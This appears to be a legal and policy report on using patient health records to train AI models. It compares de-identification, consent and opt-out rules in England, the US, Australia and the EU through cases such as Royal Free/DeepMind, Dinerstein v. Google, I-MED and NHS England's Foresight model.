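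A hospital can pass on confidential information if the patient consents, if a law requires it, or if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. Doctors and nurses who treat a patient usually rely on implied consent. A patient doesn't sign a form before a cardiologist reads her notes, because she would expect the cardiologist to read them. She is less likely to expect a software developer to read them, so implied consent doesn't extend to research.

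Removing patients' names can avoid a breach of confidentiality. In a 1999 case about the company Source Informatics, the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach confidentiality by selling anonymised prescription data for marketing. The judges reasoned that the duty protects patients' privacy, which the sale did not threaten. They didn't have to consider long medical histories, or AI agents that can search the web to identify a patient. They also gave little weight to patients who might object to how their data was used even if nobody could identify them.

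Some studies need identifiable records. A team may have to match hospital files to a cancer registry by name, or remove the names from thousands of free-text notes, which someone must first read or run software on. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 lets the authorities in England and Wales set aside the duty of confidentiality for such work. The Health Research Authority decides whether to do so for research, with advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel of professionals and lay people.

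Applicants have to show a medical purpose that is in the public interest and explain why they can't practicably ask for consent or use anonymous data. A team that wants the records of two million people, many of whom have moved or died, can usually make that case, but a team studying 200 patients who visit the same clinic every month probably can't. Approval lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so the team still needs its lawful basis and its condition under the GDPR.

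British data-protection law also treats anonymity as relative. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but has no specialist skills. AI agents make this intruder more dangerous by supplying skills that an ordinary person lacks. British courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the EU's court, so EDPS v SRB does not bind them, but they may take it into account.

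### What the 2025 Act changed

Parliament amended the British version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the main changes took effect in February 2026. The Act defines scientific research as any research "that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not. Public-health studies count as scientific research only if they are in the public interest. The Act also lets people consent to an area of research when the researchers can't yet specify their exact purposes, as long as the research follows recognised ethical standards.

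These changes are smaller than they look, because Parliament mostly moved ideas from the original GDPR's introduction into the binding text. That introduction, which guides interpretation of the law, already described research broadly, included privately funded work and accepted consent to areas of research. A company that trains a diagnostic model can now be more confident that its work counts as research, but it still needs a lawful basis. The Act also keeps a rule against research likely to cause people substantial damage or distress.

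The change to what patients must be told may matter more. Previously, a hospital that had collected information directly from Joan had to tell her before reusing it for a new purpose. Under the Act, it doesn't have to tell her about reuse for research if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided it protects her interests in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. This is practical for a study of old records, since many addresses will be out of date. But few patients read notices on a hospital's website, and they can't object to a project they don't know about.

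The Act left the duty of confidentiality in place, so a researcher who satisfies every new provision still needs consent, Section 251 approval or another justification to see confidential patient information.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give identifiable patient records to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to alert doctors when a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. The trust sent about 1.6 million partial records, which DeepMind used to test the app's safety. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood results. It did not use AI, and DeepMind was not training a model on the records.

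The trust relied on implied consent because the app was meant for patients' care. The ICO rejected this argument in July 2017. It accepted that doctors might use such an app to treat patients, but found that patients would not have expected their records to be used to test it beforehand. Someone treated for a broken wrist years earlier had no reason to think that a technology company would receive their record to test an app for kidney failure.

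The ICO found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law at the time. The trust had not told patients enough, so they could not object. It had not shown why a safety test needed 1.6 million records. Its agreement with DeepMind also had too few controls on how the company used the data. The ICO held the trust responsible because the trust was the data controller and DeepMind was working on its behalf.

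The ICO did not impose a fine. The trust promised to establish a proper legal basis for any future tests, assess their effect on privacy and pay for an independent audit. The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful. This did not contradict the ICO's finding about the earlier tests. The largest possible fine in 2017 was £500,000. It is now £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though a large fine on a hospital would reduce the money available for patient care.

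The trust might have avoided the problem by testing Streams on artificial patients, or on a much smaller set of records with the names removed. It could also have applied for approval under Section 251, but it would have had to explain why neither alternative was enough.

### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had sent. He first claimed under data-protection law, but dropped that case after the Supreme Court held in Lloyd v Google (2021) that people could not get damages under the 1998 Act merely for losing control of their data. Prismall then brought a new claim for misuse of private information, a separate wrong for which courts can award damages for loss of control.

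He used a procedure that lets one person sue for a whole group without asking its members, but only if they all have the same interest in the claim. The 1.6 million patients' records ranged from those that revealed HIV or a drug overdose to those that showed little more than a single visit. To avoid examining each patient's case, his lawyers had to argue that every member was entitled to some minimum amount of damages.

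The claim was therefore only as strong as its weakest case. The High Court considered a patient who had visited hospital once and whose record contained nothing especially sensitive. Some patients had also talked publicly about their treatment. The judge found that a patient in the weakest position had no realistic prospect of winning more than trivial damages, if they could show a breach of privacy at all, and dismissed the whole claim in May 2023. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024.

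Neither court decided that the transfer had been lawful, and the ICO's findings still stand. If Joan had been a patient at the Royal Free, the note about her drinking would have given her a stronger claim if she had sued alone than as one of 1.6 million patients. But she would have had to find out about the transfer, hire a lawyer and risk paying more in legal costs than she could win.

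## What do American and Australian law allow once records are de-identified?

Once an American or Australian hospital has properly de-identified its records, the main health privacy law in each country no longer applies to them. The hospital can then give or sell them to an AI developer without asking or telling patients. American hospitals can de-identify records by either of two methods set out in regulations. In Australia, records are de-identified if no one could reasonably identify a patient from them in the circumstances.

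### Two ways out of HIPAA

The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main American regulation on health privacy, binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. It also binds their contractors, such as a company that stores a hospital's records. It usually doesn't bind an AI developer that simply receives data from a hospital.

The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2021) explains two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of detail about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge finds that the expected recipient has only a "very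 small" chance of identifying anyone, and documents the analysis.

Suppose Joan Pickett's hospital is in Boston. Her record could take these forms:

| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Original | Joan Pickett, born 12 May 1953, hospital number 4471902, ZIP code 02139. Admitted 3 March 2021, discharged 9 March. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. |
| Safe Harbor | Woman, 67, ZIP code beginning 021. In hospital for six days in 2021. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. |
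| Expert Determination (one possible result) | Woman, 65 to 69, Massachusetts. In hospital for six days from March 2021. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. |
| Limited data set (still protected by HIPAA) | Woman, born 12 May 1953, ZIP code 02139. Admitted 3 March 2021, discharged 9 March. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. |

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes Joan's name and number and keeps only the year of each date. It can keep the first three digits of her ZIP code because more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. If she were 93, it would have to give her age as "90 or older". If her record mentioned that she ran the local university, the hospital would have to delete that too, because the last item on the list covers any other unique characteristic. But it can keep her diagnoses and the length of her stay, so her neighbour might still identify her from them.

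An expert considers whether each detail stays the same over time, whether the recipient could find it next to a name somewhere else, and how many people share it. Joan's full birth date is risky on all three counts. HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and the first three digits. A blood result may be unique to Joan, but it changes, and few outsiders could look it up. The expert might therefore make her age and address less precise but keep the month of admission. Safe Harbor would not allow the month, but a study of winter illness would need it.

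HHS gives experts a lot of freedom, requiring no particular degree and setting no number for a "very small" risk. An expert's conclusion can depend on the state, because voter lists, which can help identify patients, were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin when HHS wrote its guidance. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval, though they don't have to, and when an approval expires, the hospital doesn't get back data it has already sent out.

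HHS accepts that both de-identification methods leave some risk of identification. AI agents have probably increased that risk, but the regulation has not changed in response. As of July 2026, the government's online edition, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists no amendment after 2013.

### Research on records that HIPAA still protects

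De-identified records are not detailed enough for some projects. A model that predicts what will happen to a patient hour by hour, for example, needs precise times. Researchers can ask each patient to sign an authorisation, but that is rarely practical for a million people. A review board can waive the authorisation requirement if the project poses minimal risk to privacy and the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.

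A hospital can also share a limited data set for research without asking patients. It must remove 16 kinds of identifier, including names and record numbers, but can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone, to protect the data and to report any misuse it discovers. HIPAA still protects the data, so the hospital must act if it learns that the recipient is breaking the agreement.

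### A trade that patients can't refuse

HIPAA gives patients no right to keep their records out of a de-identified dataset. If a patient objects, the hospital can still de-identify her record and share it. A contractor can do the same if its agreement with the hospital permits it, so a billing company she has never heard of might supply her medical history to an AI developer.

A hospital generally needs a patient's written permission to sell protected records, but not to sell de-identified ones. The data company IQVIA has built a large business partly on prescription and medical records that don't include patients' names. A group of American hospital systems founded Truveta, which sells access to its members' de-identified records. Buying access can be much quicker for a developer than negotiating with each hospital.

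The duties of a buyer of de-identified records depend mainly on its contract. HIPAA doesn't require the seller to forbid re-identification, and it doesn't prohibit attempts by buyers it doesn't cover. Since 2021, California has partly filled this gap by requiring contracts for the sale of de-identified patient records to include such a ban. Research archives can set stricter terms, as the National Institutes of Health did when it restricted the sharing of generative models.

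The First Amendment also limits how states can restrict the trade. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale for marketing of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. The case concerned doctors' privacy, so it doesn't settle what a state could do to protect patients' privacy.

### Dinerstein v. Google

In 2017, Google and the University of Chicago announced that they were using machine learning to predict patients' future health problems. The university gave Google the records of all adults treated at its hospital between January 2010 and June 2016, without names but with the dates of care and doctors' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, supplied records for the same study without the dates or notes.

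Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. He argued that Google could identify people by matching the dates in their records to location data from their phones. He said the Google apps on his own phone could show which hospital buildings he visited and when. He did not allege that Google had identified anyone. He also argued that the university had sold the records, because in return it got a permanent licence to use the trained models for its own research.

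In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois took the second argument seriously. The transfer appeared to meet the conditions for a limited data set, and review boards had approved the study. But a hospital that shares protected records for research may accept only a fee that covers its costs, and the judge thought the licence could count as payment. The judge therefore found it plausible that the university had broken its promise not to sell Dinerstein's information without his written permission.

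He still lost because he could not show that this had cost him money. He had signed a form giving up any share of the profits from research, and the judge found no basis for treating his medical information as his property. Illinois courts had not recognised a right to sue for breach of medical confidentiality, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue either.

In July 2023, an appeals court dismissed the whole case on a different ground. Federal courts hear a claim only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury, and the judges found that Dinerstein had not. They considered the risk of re-identification hypothetical, according to *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

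The appeals court never decided whether the transfer was lawful, so Morgan Lewis reads too much into the ruling when it concludes that a company must show "some bad intent or actual bad act" before a court will hold it responsible for such data. It is still unclear whether a hospital that trades a limited data set for a free AI model counts as selling its patients' records. A hospital can avoid the question by first having an expert determine that the data is de-identified, since it may sell de-identified records.

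Other patients will find it hard to get a ruling from the federal courts. *How Close Is Close Enough* (Hua, 2026) examines the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in TransUnion v. Ramirez, which requires people who sue over a breach of a statute to show harm closely related to a kind that courts have traditionally recognised. Privacy laws often deal with new kinds of harm, so this requirement may block claims that legislators meant to allow.

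### Apps, DNA tests and 23andMe

HIPAA protects what Joan tells her doctor about how much she drinks, but it usually doesn't apply if she enters the same information in an app she found herself. Sherman (2026), in *The US AI health data collision*, notes that many American companies have far more freedom than hospitals and insurers to train AI on the same data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, but no general federal privacy law covers the data that HIPAA leaves out.

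The DNA-testing company 23andMe sold its tests directly to the public, so HIPAA didn't cover it. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it had data on about 15 million customers, and its privacy policy allowed it to transfer the data to a buyer. More than two dozen states went to court to argue that it needed each customer's consent to do so. In June 2025, a judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of the company's founders.

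The new owner promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, which was a better outcome than many had feared. The drug company Regeneron, which had earlier won an auction with a $256 million bid, had also promised to respect the policy. But customers had little say in who bought the company, so they depended heavily on the buyer's promises.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires companies to get consent for many uses of health data outside HIPAA and lets people sue. General privacy laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also require consent for sensitive data. All four laws exempt de-identified data, so they protect some app data that HIPAA doesn't cover but do little to restrict the trade in de-identified records.

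In federal court, a claim may fail even when the data is identifiable. A man sued the publisher of the website Verywell Health for disclosing his searches about genital warts. In February 2026, a court in California found no concrete injury because nothing in the search terms tied them to his own medical history (Inside Class Actions, *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under POPA*, 2026).

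### The limit on sending data abroad

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 applies to health data even if it is de-identified, anonymised or encrypted. It restricts deals that would give large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies closely tied to them. The rule covers genomic data on more than 100 people and ordinary health records on more than 10,000, counting all transfers over 12 months.

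Suppose a company in Boston has bought 12,000 de-identified records of patients with heart failure. HIPAA would not stop it from selling them to an AI company in Shanghai, but this rule would. Splitting the sale into 6,000 records in January and 6,000 in June would not avoid the rule. The Boston company could hire the Shanghai one to work on its computer systems, but only if it followed federal security requirements designed to keep the contractor from accessing the records. If the data included more than 100 genomes, the rule would prohibit that arrangement too, unless an exemption applied. The rule exempts some clinical research and applications for drug approval.

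The rule can also cover a trained model. In one of its examples, a company knows that its chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on, so the rule bars the company from selling access to buyers in the listed countries. This gives developers who want to sell a health record model abroad another reason to test it for memorisation.

It is unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. Sherman reports that the team responsible has lost most of its staff, although prosecutors have ten years to bring a case. A separate 2024 law on data brokers covers only data that someone could reasonably link to a person or device, so it does not cover properly de-identified records.

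The Justice Department's approach is hard to reconcile with HIPAA's. If de-identified records are dangerous when held by a foreign government with plenty of other data and computing power, they may also be risky when held by a large American data broker. The approaches differ partly because the Justice Department's rule is about national security, and a foreign government might learn something useful about the American population without identifying any patient.

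### I-MED and the scans behind Annalise.ai

I-MED, Australia's largest medical imaging company, runs about 250 clinics. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it gave patients' scans to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, which was developing software to help radiologists read scans. After news reports about the sharing in September 2024, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, began preliminary inquiries.

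According to the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, the company shared fewer than 30 million studies and a similar number of written reports. A study is one complete imaging session and may contain many images. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent. It argued that it didn't have to, because the data was no longer personal information under the Privacy Act 1988.

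I-MED separated the data from its main records and used software to find text in it. It replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with codes produced by hashing, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same code. It shifted dates at random, merged unusual values into large groups, and blacked out any text in a scan or near its edge. Annalise.ai had to store the data securely and could not pass it on or do anything that would make patients identifiable.

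The process sometimes failed, and Annalise.ai received personal information by mistake. It found a "very small number" of these cases and reported them to I-MED. The companies then deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC does not give an exact number, but its staff looked at samples of the data and found nothing that identified a patient.

In July 2025, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind closed the inquiries, satisfied that the risk of re-identification was low enough for the data not to count as personal information and that the companies had handled the errors properly. The report presents the case as an example of good practice but warns that it is not an endorsement, and the commissioner could still open a full investigation.

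I-MED's precautions were much stronger than those for the Australian medical bills that anyone could download in 2016. Its contract and secure storage matter because the Australian test depends partly on who has the data and what they can do with it. But the published report leaves some technical questions open. Unless the company adds a secret value to phone numbers before hashing them, an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. The data also included CT scans, and the list of precautions doesn't mention removing faces from scans of the head.

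Under American law, I-MED's hashed names would have failed Safe Harbor, which doesn't allow codes calculated from a patient's own details. An expert could still have approved the records after finding the overall risk of identifying patients very small, so the result might have been the same.

### What European law would probably have required

Under the GDPR, the scans would have remained personal data for I-MED, which had the original records. I-MED would probably have had to tell patients what kind of company would receive the scans, and to assess the risks in writing. It might not have needed consent, because it could have tried to rely on the research condition.

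It is less certain whether the scans would have been personal data for Annalise.ai, because I-MED partly owned Annalise.ai, de-identification had missed some identifying details, and European regulators would not have relied on the contract alone. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised Annalise.ai to treat everything it received as personal data.

A European regulator could also have asked why the project needed so many studies. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that Annalise.ai's chest X-ray software was trained on more than 800,000 images. I-MED also supplied other types of scan, so the number of studies it shared isn't directly comparable with the number of training images, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

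### Is de-identification enough?

The best argument for the American and Australian approach is that it lets useful research start quickly. A hospital that follows Safe Harbor can check its data against a list and share it without waiting for anyone's permission, whereas a permit under the European Health Data Space may take eight months or more. Small hospitals and start-ups, which can't afford many lawyers, benefit from a rule they can apply themselves. There is also little documented harm from this approach.

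I-MED defends its own project similarly. In its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*, the company says it followed frameworks from the regulator and Australia's national science agency, and aimed to improve diagnosis and care. A tool that helps radiologists notice a tumour could benefit many of the patients whose scans trained it.

Harm is hard to document when few patients know which companies have their records. Those who find out may fail in an American federal court because they can't show an injury. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving damage, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. That would seldom be true of a company that followed the regulator's guidance.

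De-identification also doesn't help patients who object to the use itself. University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans* reports that some angry patients were avoiding I-MED. The company's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with research bodies, but only 20% of Australians read and understand such policies. Patients who put off a scan because they distrust the clinic risk their health, even if nobody ever identifies them.

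Both countries could fix some of this without slowing research much. Hospitals could publish a list of the companies that receive de-identified records and what each one uses them for. The law could also forbid recipients to re-identify patients, except in good-faith security research. Neither measure would require a hospital to contact a million people, and the list would at least let patients find out where their records had gone.

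## Can patients refuse, and can they withdraw after a model is trained?

Patients can often stop researchers from seeing records that identify them, but in England and the United States they usually can't keep their de-identified records out of research. Volunteers in a project such as UK Biobank can leave at any time. Leaving keeps a person's record out of future studies, but it doesn't change a model already trained on that record. The developer has to retrain the model without the record to be certain of removing its influence.

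### From a signature to no choice at all

The oldest form of choice is consent to one study. A researcher explains a project on heart failure to Joan Pickett, and she signs or declines. If the team later wants to use her data in a liver study, it has to ask again. This gives her the most control over each use, but a team that needs two million old records can't ask everyone.

Under broad consent, people agree once to future research described only in general terms. Participants in All of Us, an American research programme, gave this consent when they enrolled. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) used their de-identified records to test an AI system that writes exercise plans. Few participants probably had this use in mind when they enrolled, but their consent covered it.

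Dynamic consent lets people change their choices over time through an online account. Joan could allow university research, refuse companies, and later block one study she dislikes. The CHRIS study in northern Italy has worked this way since 2011. The system's weak point is people who don't respond. If Joan never opens a message about a new study, the project must either include her, which turns the system into an opt-out, or leave her out, along with many people who wouldn't have minded being included.

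With an opt-out, researchers use the data unless the patient objects, but sometimes patients have no say. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested language models in a secure environment holding pseudonymised records of 2,125,549 people in Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers did not need individual patients' consent. Only the institutions acting as data controllers could refuse. They were told about the study in advance and could withdraw all their patients.

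| Form of choice | What Joan can stop |
|---|---|
| Consent to one study | That study, or her further part in it |
| Broad consent | All the project's future research, but usually not one study at a time |
| Dynamic consent | Particular studies or kinds of use, from then on |
| Opt-out | The uses that the rule covers, if she knows about it and acts |
| No choice | Nothing, though whoever controls her record may refuse for her |

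AI models fit badly into all of these. A study ends once it has answered its question, but people can use a model trained on health records in ways nobody foresaw when it was trained. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes whether consent to one project permits a developer to build the data into a general scientific model as a particularly difficult question. If Joan agreed to a study of heart failure, her consent probably doesn't extend that far. Broad consent covers more, but someone who agreed to "health research" in 2008 was not thinking of a model that a company might later sell.

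### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

The largest dispute in Britain over patient refusal and withdrawal concerns Foresight, an AI model built by researchers at University College London and King's College London. They trained it in NHS England's secure data environment on the de-identified health records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and included hospital admissions, diagnoses, procedures, medications and vaccinations.

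*Foresight*, a set of slides by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025), describes a model with 243 million parameters, about five times as many as the model Stibbe and colleagues tested for memorisation. It was trained on roughly eight billion medical events from eight datasets (NHS England puts the number of events above ten billion). Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power. According to NHS England, the data and the model stayed inside the secure environment, and neither company could see them.

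The developers had a good scientific reason to want everyone's records. An earlier version of the model was trained on the records of 1.5 million patients at one London hospital trust, and a national dataset includes far more people who have rare diseases or belong to minority groups. King's College London stressed that data on this scale was available only through NHS England's environment.

Doctors' representatives objected to the use of GP records to train Foresight. During the pandemic, NHS England's predecessor began collecting coded data from these records across England for research and planning related to Covid-19. On 29 May 2025, soon after the developers announced Foresight, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley, a GP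 leader at the medical association, told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that the doctors had not known anyone was training an AI model on this data. Kamila Hawthorne, the college's chair, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its scope.

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, but it defended the work so far. It said approved researchers had done the work under a data sharing agreement, which the GP Profession Advisory Group, a panel of doctors' representatives, had reviewed. It also said NHS staff would check any results before they left the environment.

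### Was it Covid-19 research, and who approved it?

The developers presented Foresight as Covid-19 research. They planned to test how well it predicted about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and throughout 2023, when the pandemic's indirect effects might still show. They repeated in their slides that the data was available only for Covid-19 research.

The same slides list three aims: to show that the NHS can train AI on national data at scale, to predict the direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19, and to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data. The first and third would make just as much sense without the pandemic. A GP who had handed over records for an emergency could reasonably feel that the emergency had become a pretext, even if the planned tests were about Covid-19.

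The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO in July 2025. Its complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), focuses on Foresight's approval. Foresight was one of more than 100 projects under an umbrella agreement held by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity whose board approved each project. The GP panel had discussed the umbrella agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but work on Foresight began only in 2023, and medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the public minutes.

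NHS England and medConfidential could therefore both be right about the GP panel. The doctors had reviewed the agreement, but apparently nobody had shown them the AI project that later ran under it, so Joan's GP probably wouldn't consider that being asked.

According to the complaint, the minutes of the Advisory Group for Data (2025), which advises NHS England on data requests, record that in June 2025 NHS England took away HDR UK's power to approve new projects. A week later the group reviewed projects that HDR UK had approved but that had not yet started, and did not support most of them. This suggests that HDR UK's board had been less strict than the group, though we can't infer how the group would have judged Foresight. medConfidential accuses HDR UK of deceiving NHS England, but the gaps it found would also be likely under a loose emergency procedure that everybody kept using for too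 long.

The parties also disagreed about whether Foresight used personal data. The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre is run by HDR UK, called the data "anonymous", and a government minister called it "anonymised". medConfidential pointed out that a code still linked each patient's events, and that the birth dates of three children would almost certainly single out their mother, as delivery dates did for many women in the Australian data. Michael Chapman of NHS England conceded, according to ZME Science, that with data this rich nobody could completely rule out a person being identified.

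According to the complaint, NHS England maintained in 2025 that the project involved no personal data. In 2026 medConfidential wrote that the health department, HDR UK, the developers and the ICO all agreed that it did. If so, NHS England's side has conceded an important point, because patients' rights to object and to have data erased apply only to personal data. But medConfidential is a party to the dispute, and the others don't seem to have announced this agreement.

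### A preprint without results

In August 2026, the Foresight team released a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. medConfidential says the preprint reports no results from the secure environment because the researchers had not asked staff to check any before the pause. The group asks what the enthusiastic announcement of May 2025 was based on. In its view, the team must produce checked results, admit that the announcement had no basis, or admit that it bypassed the output check.

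A more innocent possibility is that the announcement described what the developers hoped the model would do. The 2025 slides fit this reading, since they list the planned measures of accuracy and a simpler model for comparison but give no scores. NHS England's case study also uses the word "potential" throughout, although it describes the work as "groundbreaking". Nobody outside the environment has seen any figures, and until the team publishes some, there is no public evidence that training on 57 million records produced a better model than training on one million would have.

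Foresight still appears to be on hold 18 months after the pause. NHS England's page described it as "currently paused" in a copy stored in July 2026, although staff had last edited the page a year earlier. medConfidential, writing after the preprint came out, says that nobody has submitted the project for approval. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it. Neither NHS England's internal review nor any finding by the ICO seems to be public. medConfidential understood that in July 2025 the model was in a locked folder inside the secure environment.

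### What England's two opt-outs cover

Patients in England can register two separate objections. A type 1 opt-out, a form they hand in at their GP surgery, stops the practice from sending out their identifiable records for purposes other than their care. The national data opt-out, available since May 2018, also covers confidential information held by hospitals and other health bodies. Patients can set it online, by phone or in the NHS App.

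About one in 20 patients has registered the national opt-out. More than a million did so in the summer of 2021, when the government announced a plan to collect GP records from across England, then shelved it after an outcry. People evidently use an opt-out when a plan worries them and news coverage explains how to opt out.

Suppose Joan has set the national opt-out and three teams want her hospital record. The first needs names to match patients to another database, and has Section 251 approval to set aside the duty of confidentiality. The hospital must leave her record out. The second wants pseudonymised records in a secure environment, and NHS England will normally include hers. The third is tracing an outbreak of an infectious disease, and will get her record with her name on it.

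The opt-out also does not apply when a law or court requires disclosure, when there is an overriding public interest, or when the patient has agreed to the particular study. Someone who has opted out can therefore still volunteer for UK Biobank. The national cancer register has a separate opt-out.

The second team's case matters most for AI, because developers of health record models seldom need names. The national opt-out applies to "confidential patient information", which the law defines as information that identifies the patient, alone or together with other information that its holder has or is likely to get. NHS England maintains that de-identified records in its environment fall outside this definition. medConfidential objects that NHS England still relies on a 2012 ICO code, although the ICO's newer guidance says plainly that pseudonymised data is personal data.

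That objection is not fully conclusive, because "personal data" and "confidential patient information" are separate legal terms. But both depend on whether someone could work out who the patient is, so some de-identified histories could meet either definition if AI agents can identify the patients.

The two opt-outs worked differently in Foresight. The GP records of patients with a type 1 opt-out were not in the pandemic collection, so the model couldn't learn from them. According to ZME Science, these patients' hospital visits and vaccinations were still in the training data. NHS England did not apply the national opt-out, and medConfidential accepts that this is legitimate for pandemic work. If Foresight was not really pandemic research, NHS England could not use that reason for disregarding the opt-out and would have to rely on its argument about de-identified data.

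Researchers can't offer patients more control, because NHS England decides whether to apply the opt-out to a dataset. According to medConfidential, it doesn't ask researchers whether they would prefer to exclude people who have objected.

### GP records under the Health Bill

GPs had standing to object to Foresight because each practice is the data controller for its patients' records. The Health Bill, before Parliament in May 2026, could weaken that position by providing for a single patient record, which would bring together what GPs, hospitals and other services hold about a person.

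Booth and Smith (2026), in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026*, write that the health secretary would set the rules on access to this record. They also write that everyone would have one whether they wanted it or not, and that ministers might weaken the existing opt-outs or make people register them again. The warning about opt-outs is a prediction by opponents of the Bill. The claim that the health secretary would control access is more credible, because medConfidential's 2025 complaint noted that a health secretary had already said they intended to take decisions about GP data away from the profession.

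Having one decision-maker would help research, as UK Biobank's long wait for its participants' GP records showed. But a practice that doubts that a project is proper can now refuse or complain on its patients' behalf, as GPs' representatives did in 2025. If a minister wrote the rules and also promoted the project, as ministers promoted Foresight, patients who objected would have to rely on the opt-out and on the minister to keep it.

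### The European opt-out and its exceptions

The European Health Data Space will give patients a broader right to refuse. From March 2029, when most of its rules on research access start to apply, people in the EU will be able to opt out of all secondary use under the scheme at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. Unlike the English national opt-out, it covers pseudonymised records:

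| | England's national data opt-out | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised records | Normally not covered | Covered, if the data holder can tell whose they are |
| Main exceptions | Infectious disease, legal duties, overriding public interest | Public bodies' work on public health, policy and statistics, and important public-interest research, where national law allows |
| Projects under way | Data already released stays with the recipient | Projects with an earlier permit may continue |

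The European exceptions apply only if a country chooses to pass a law that lets public bodies, or organisations working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. The applicant must explain why it can't get the data another way in time. A company that wants to train a commercial model wouldn't qualify unless a public body had entrusted it with such a task. Countries can also protect genetic data more strictly, and some may require consent for its use.

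The rule about existing projects could delay the effect of an opt-out, because a permit can last ten years. If Joan lived in Belgium and opted out a week after a company got its permit, the company could keep using her record until the permit expired. An opt-out therefore protects people most if they register it before the system opens.

Data holders also don't have to collect extra information just to find the records of people who have opted out. If a registry has destroyed the key to its codes, it can't tell which row is Joan's, so her row stays in the data despite her refusal. This is sensible, because otherwise the registry would have to re-identify everybody to remove a few people.

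### Leaving UK Biobank

When volunteers joined UK Biobank, it offered them three ways to withdraw later. Under "no further contact", the project stops contacting them but keeps following their health through their medical records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new records but keeps using what it has. Only "no further use" takes a participant's data out of future research. UK Biobank then destroys the person's samples, as far as staff can trace them, and keeps a minimal record that the person took part.

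Researchers who already have the data receive a list of codes for people who have withdrawn, and must exclude those people's data from later analyses. They don't redo finished analyses. If a paper reports an average over 400,000 people, that average still includes those who have since withdrawn, which does them little harm.

The project can't remove a participant's data from every copy. The 158 participants who asked to leave after the Xianyu listings could stop future use of their data on the platform, but they couldn't recall files that had already leaked. If an institution still had a downloaded copy, removing their data from it depended on researchers reading an email and acting on it. Withdrawal also doesn't change a published model such as Delphi-2M.

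### The right to erasure and its research exception

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. One is that the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. This ground doesn't apply if a patient signed a consent form but the university relies on its public task as the legal basis. The patient would have to object to the use instead, and an objection fails if the research is necessary for a task carried out in the public interest.

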